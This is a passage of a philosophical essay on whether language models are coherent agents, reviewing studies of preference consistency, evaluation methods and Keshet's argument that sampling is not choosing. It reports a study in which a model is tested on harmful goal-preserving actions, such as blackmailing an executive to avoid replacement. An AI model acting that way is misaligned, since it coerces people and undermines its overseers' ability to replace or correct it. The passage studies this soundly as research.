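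A low value doesn't establish that a system is a steady agent with the wrong goal, nor does a high value establish that there is no agent. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast has a low value because its error is all bias, but it has no goal. An archer with shaky hands may have a high value because her arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye, even though she aims at it every time. Hägele and colleagues found something similar to the archer's case when they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger models had apparently learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

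This kind of inconsistency can also be partly corrected. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. This resembles a committee that reaches steadier decisions than its members do. But once a system has sent an email or deleted a file, it usually can't average that action with other attempts.

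### Preferences that fit one ranking

An earlier study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions and reversed the order of the options. Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose at random.

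Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They represent each model's preferences by giving every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows the value to fluctuate from one answer to the next. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 1, the model will pick x about 76 per cent of the time.

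This formula shows why the two studies don't contradict each other. A model can have a stable ranking on average and still give the other answer in nearly a quarter of its attempts. The studies also tested different tasks. A model can state a preference between two outcomes with one letter, but repairing software takes many steps, and small variations can add up.

The orderly ranking is evidence against the idea that models pick answers at random, but it is weaker evidence that they have a value system. The man choosing a flat could have had consistent preferences because some process weighed his motives without his knowledge, and the same may be true of a model. Averaging can also hide how a model chooses each answer. If a model always chose the first option, averaging its answers over both orders would make it look indifferent, even though it followed a firm rule every time. We also don't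 know whether a model would act on its stated preferences between states of the world.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied that last problem in one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They set up conflicts in which the model could preserve a goal only by doing something harmful. In a typical case, an assistant can avoid replacement, and so keep serving its assigned goal, only by blackmailing an executive. They presented the same conflicts in eight formats, from the simplest, where the model had to answer with a single letter, to the most realistic, where it had to use tools to find the relevant facts in a mailbox.

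In the simplest format, the model's answers looked like the result of weighing goals against harms. Jaipersaud and Creager first had it compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used the answers to rate each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then predicted how it would resolve conflicts between a goal and a harm by adding the effects of the two ratings. These predictions explained more than half of the variation in cases they had held back.

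Some of these results held in the other formats. When the model was asked for a choice and then for an action, its choice almost perfectly predicted whether it would make the harmful tool call. Adding a fictional story made refusal more likely but largely preserved the order of the conflicts from most to least risky. But the model took harmful actions more often when it had to respond with a tool call instead of ordinary text, and less often when it had to discover the conflict for itself.

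Jaipersaud and Creager found that low rates of harmful action in their simulated workplaces came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, so refusals do not explain most of that reduction. Suppose that in 100 runs one model does the harmful thing in 10, refuses in 10 and never reaches a decision in 80, while another does the harmful thing in 10 and refuses in 90. Both act harmfully in 10 per cent of runs, but the first does so in half of the runs in which it reaches a decision. If a safety test reports only the overall rate, readers could therefore mistake a model's failure to find the relevant email for a principle against blackmail.

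### Chance, context and the missing principle

A person who contradicts herself may be careless, may respond to different things depending on who she is with, or may have no settled way of deciding. Distinguishing these possibilities in an AI system takes different tests.

Random variation is the easiest to detect, because it appears when someone sends exactly the same prompt many times. To detect the effect of context, we have to change something that should make no difference and see whether the answers change. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes a consistency score for this, which is the share of pairs of answers that agree when the same question is asked in several wordings. Four wordings give six pairs, so if three answers agree and one differs, the score is 0.5. But a low score could reflect either the wording or chance, so the tester also has to repeat each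 wording to tell which.

Sensitivity to context isn't always a fault, since an assistant should advise a child differently from a surgeon. Jaipersaud and Creager changed only the form of the response and found an effect that is harder to justify, because whether a model answers in a sentence or by operating a tool isn't normally a reason for or against blackmail.

A system can pass both tests and still work against itself. Suppose a clinic uses a model in the mornings to advise patients, and a drug company uses the same model in the afternoons to write advertisements. Even if each request is repeated a hundred times and reworded, the model always advises a certain patient to avoid a sedative and always writes advertisements encouraging people like her to try it. If the clinic and the company each define a correct result, the system makes no errors. Yet its afternoon work undoes its morning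 work, as with Rovane's inspector who kept a smuggler's accounts at night.

This system lacks substantive unity because its ends defeat one another. It might still have procedural unity if it had a policy of following its current instructions, just as Harriet Smith had a policy of following Emma's advice. Or it might have no policy, and each set of instructions might trigger a different pattern of behaviour. Its answers would be the same either way, just as the woman with the job offer gives the same answers in cases two and three.

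A more informative test would put both requests into one conversation and check whether the system recognised the conflict, settled it, and settled similar conflicts the same way afterwards. List and Pettit expect something like this from a group that deserves to count as an agent. Perrier and Bennett suggest a related test, which they call recovery. The tester leads an agent away from its original description of itself, perhaps with a misleading prompt, and then measures how far it returns after corrections. If the distance was 10 after the misleading prompt and is 2 after the correction, the agent has recovered 80 per cent. In their test, though, someone else supplies the corrections. The woman in case two could fail by her own standard and might notice this herself, so a better sign that a system has a principle would be that it found and corrected its own departures without anybody pointing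 them out.

### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no test of this kind could show that today's language models are agents of the sort that can bear responsibility. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program then picks one, often partly at random. The same prompt may therefore lead to a promise one time and a refusal the next. Keshet objects that although this looks a little like choosing between alternatives, randomness only makes the result uncertain and doesn't give it an author.

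The argument as a whole has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its acts as its own.
3. An agent that meets these conditions has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models don't meet these conditions.

Keshet concludes that responsibility for what models do remains with the people and institutions that build and use them. He explains the second premise by comparing a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22 degrees. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has only malfunctioned, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks a model's sentences are like that number, because training rewarded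 the model for predicting words, not for understanding them, and because it has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown what it produces.

Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing, but this does little to support the fourth premise. A programmer can remove the randomness by having the program always pick the most probable token, and Keshet wouldn't regard the result as an agent either. Similarly, if there were some randomness in the woman's brain when she decided to stay with her friend, that wouldn't show that she hadn't decided. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models don't sample from their own outputs during training, but Arbel and colleagues describe a later stage in which models attempt mathematical and programming problems and receive a reward for correct answers. Such a model has learned from its own attempts as well as from human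 text. That doesn't prove that its words mean anything to it, but it weakens the claim that it has only learned which words usually follow which.

Functionalists believe that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, defined by what causes it and what it causes. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs as a person wouldn't show that a system's states meant anything to it. That is a fair reply to someone who considers only outputs, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Two systems could give the same answers while only one was organised in the right way.

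A better functionalist argument would start with what a commitment does. When the woman promised to help her friend, she stopped treating the month as free, she would have regarded leaving as a failure, and she could have explained why. If a state in an artificial system had all these effects, the functionalist would say that the system was committed. Someone who insisted that the state must also mean something to the system would have to say what was missing. If the answer is consciousness, they would need a separate argument that commitment depends on consciousness, which isn't obvious.

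Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes views that would support this reply, without endorsing any of them. On one view, a system believes or intends something if it is disposed to act in the right ways. On another, it must contain the right internal representations. Ward's own condition is that a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour in a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. A chess program adapts very well, but only to chess, while a language model can handle almost any subject but may change its behaviour because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt.

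The functionalist therefore can't defend AI agency in general, because whether a system is an agent depends on how it is organised. Keshet observes that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another produce an excuse for breaking one. A person might do the same, but if she hears both statements read back to her, she can change what she does next. A model shown both texts can probably write a paragraph that reconciles them. But unless the system keeps that paragraph or is itself changed, the conflict will have no effect on its next conversation.

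A system with a lasting memory might have a stronger claim to be one agent. Suppose it recorded how it had resolved the conflict, applied the same solution to new cases for months, and corrected itself when it failed to follow it. Keshet could say that this was still only text influencing other text. The functionalist would answer that a principle of choice need only be a rule that governs later conduct and lets the system detect its own mistakes.

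Korsgaard would also ask whether the system regarded the principle as expressing itself. Asking the system would be no use, since Hao and Ho's training shows how readily a model can acquire a new answer to such questions. It would be more convincing if the system examined its own goals, found a reason to change one, and then acted differently in many situations as a result. When Ward reviewed the evidence in early 2025, he knew of no test for this ability.
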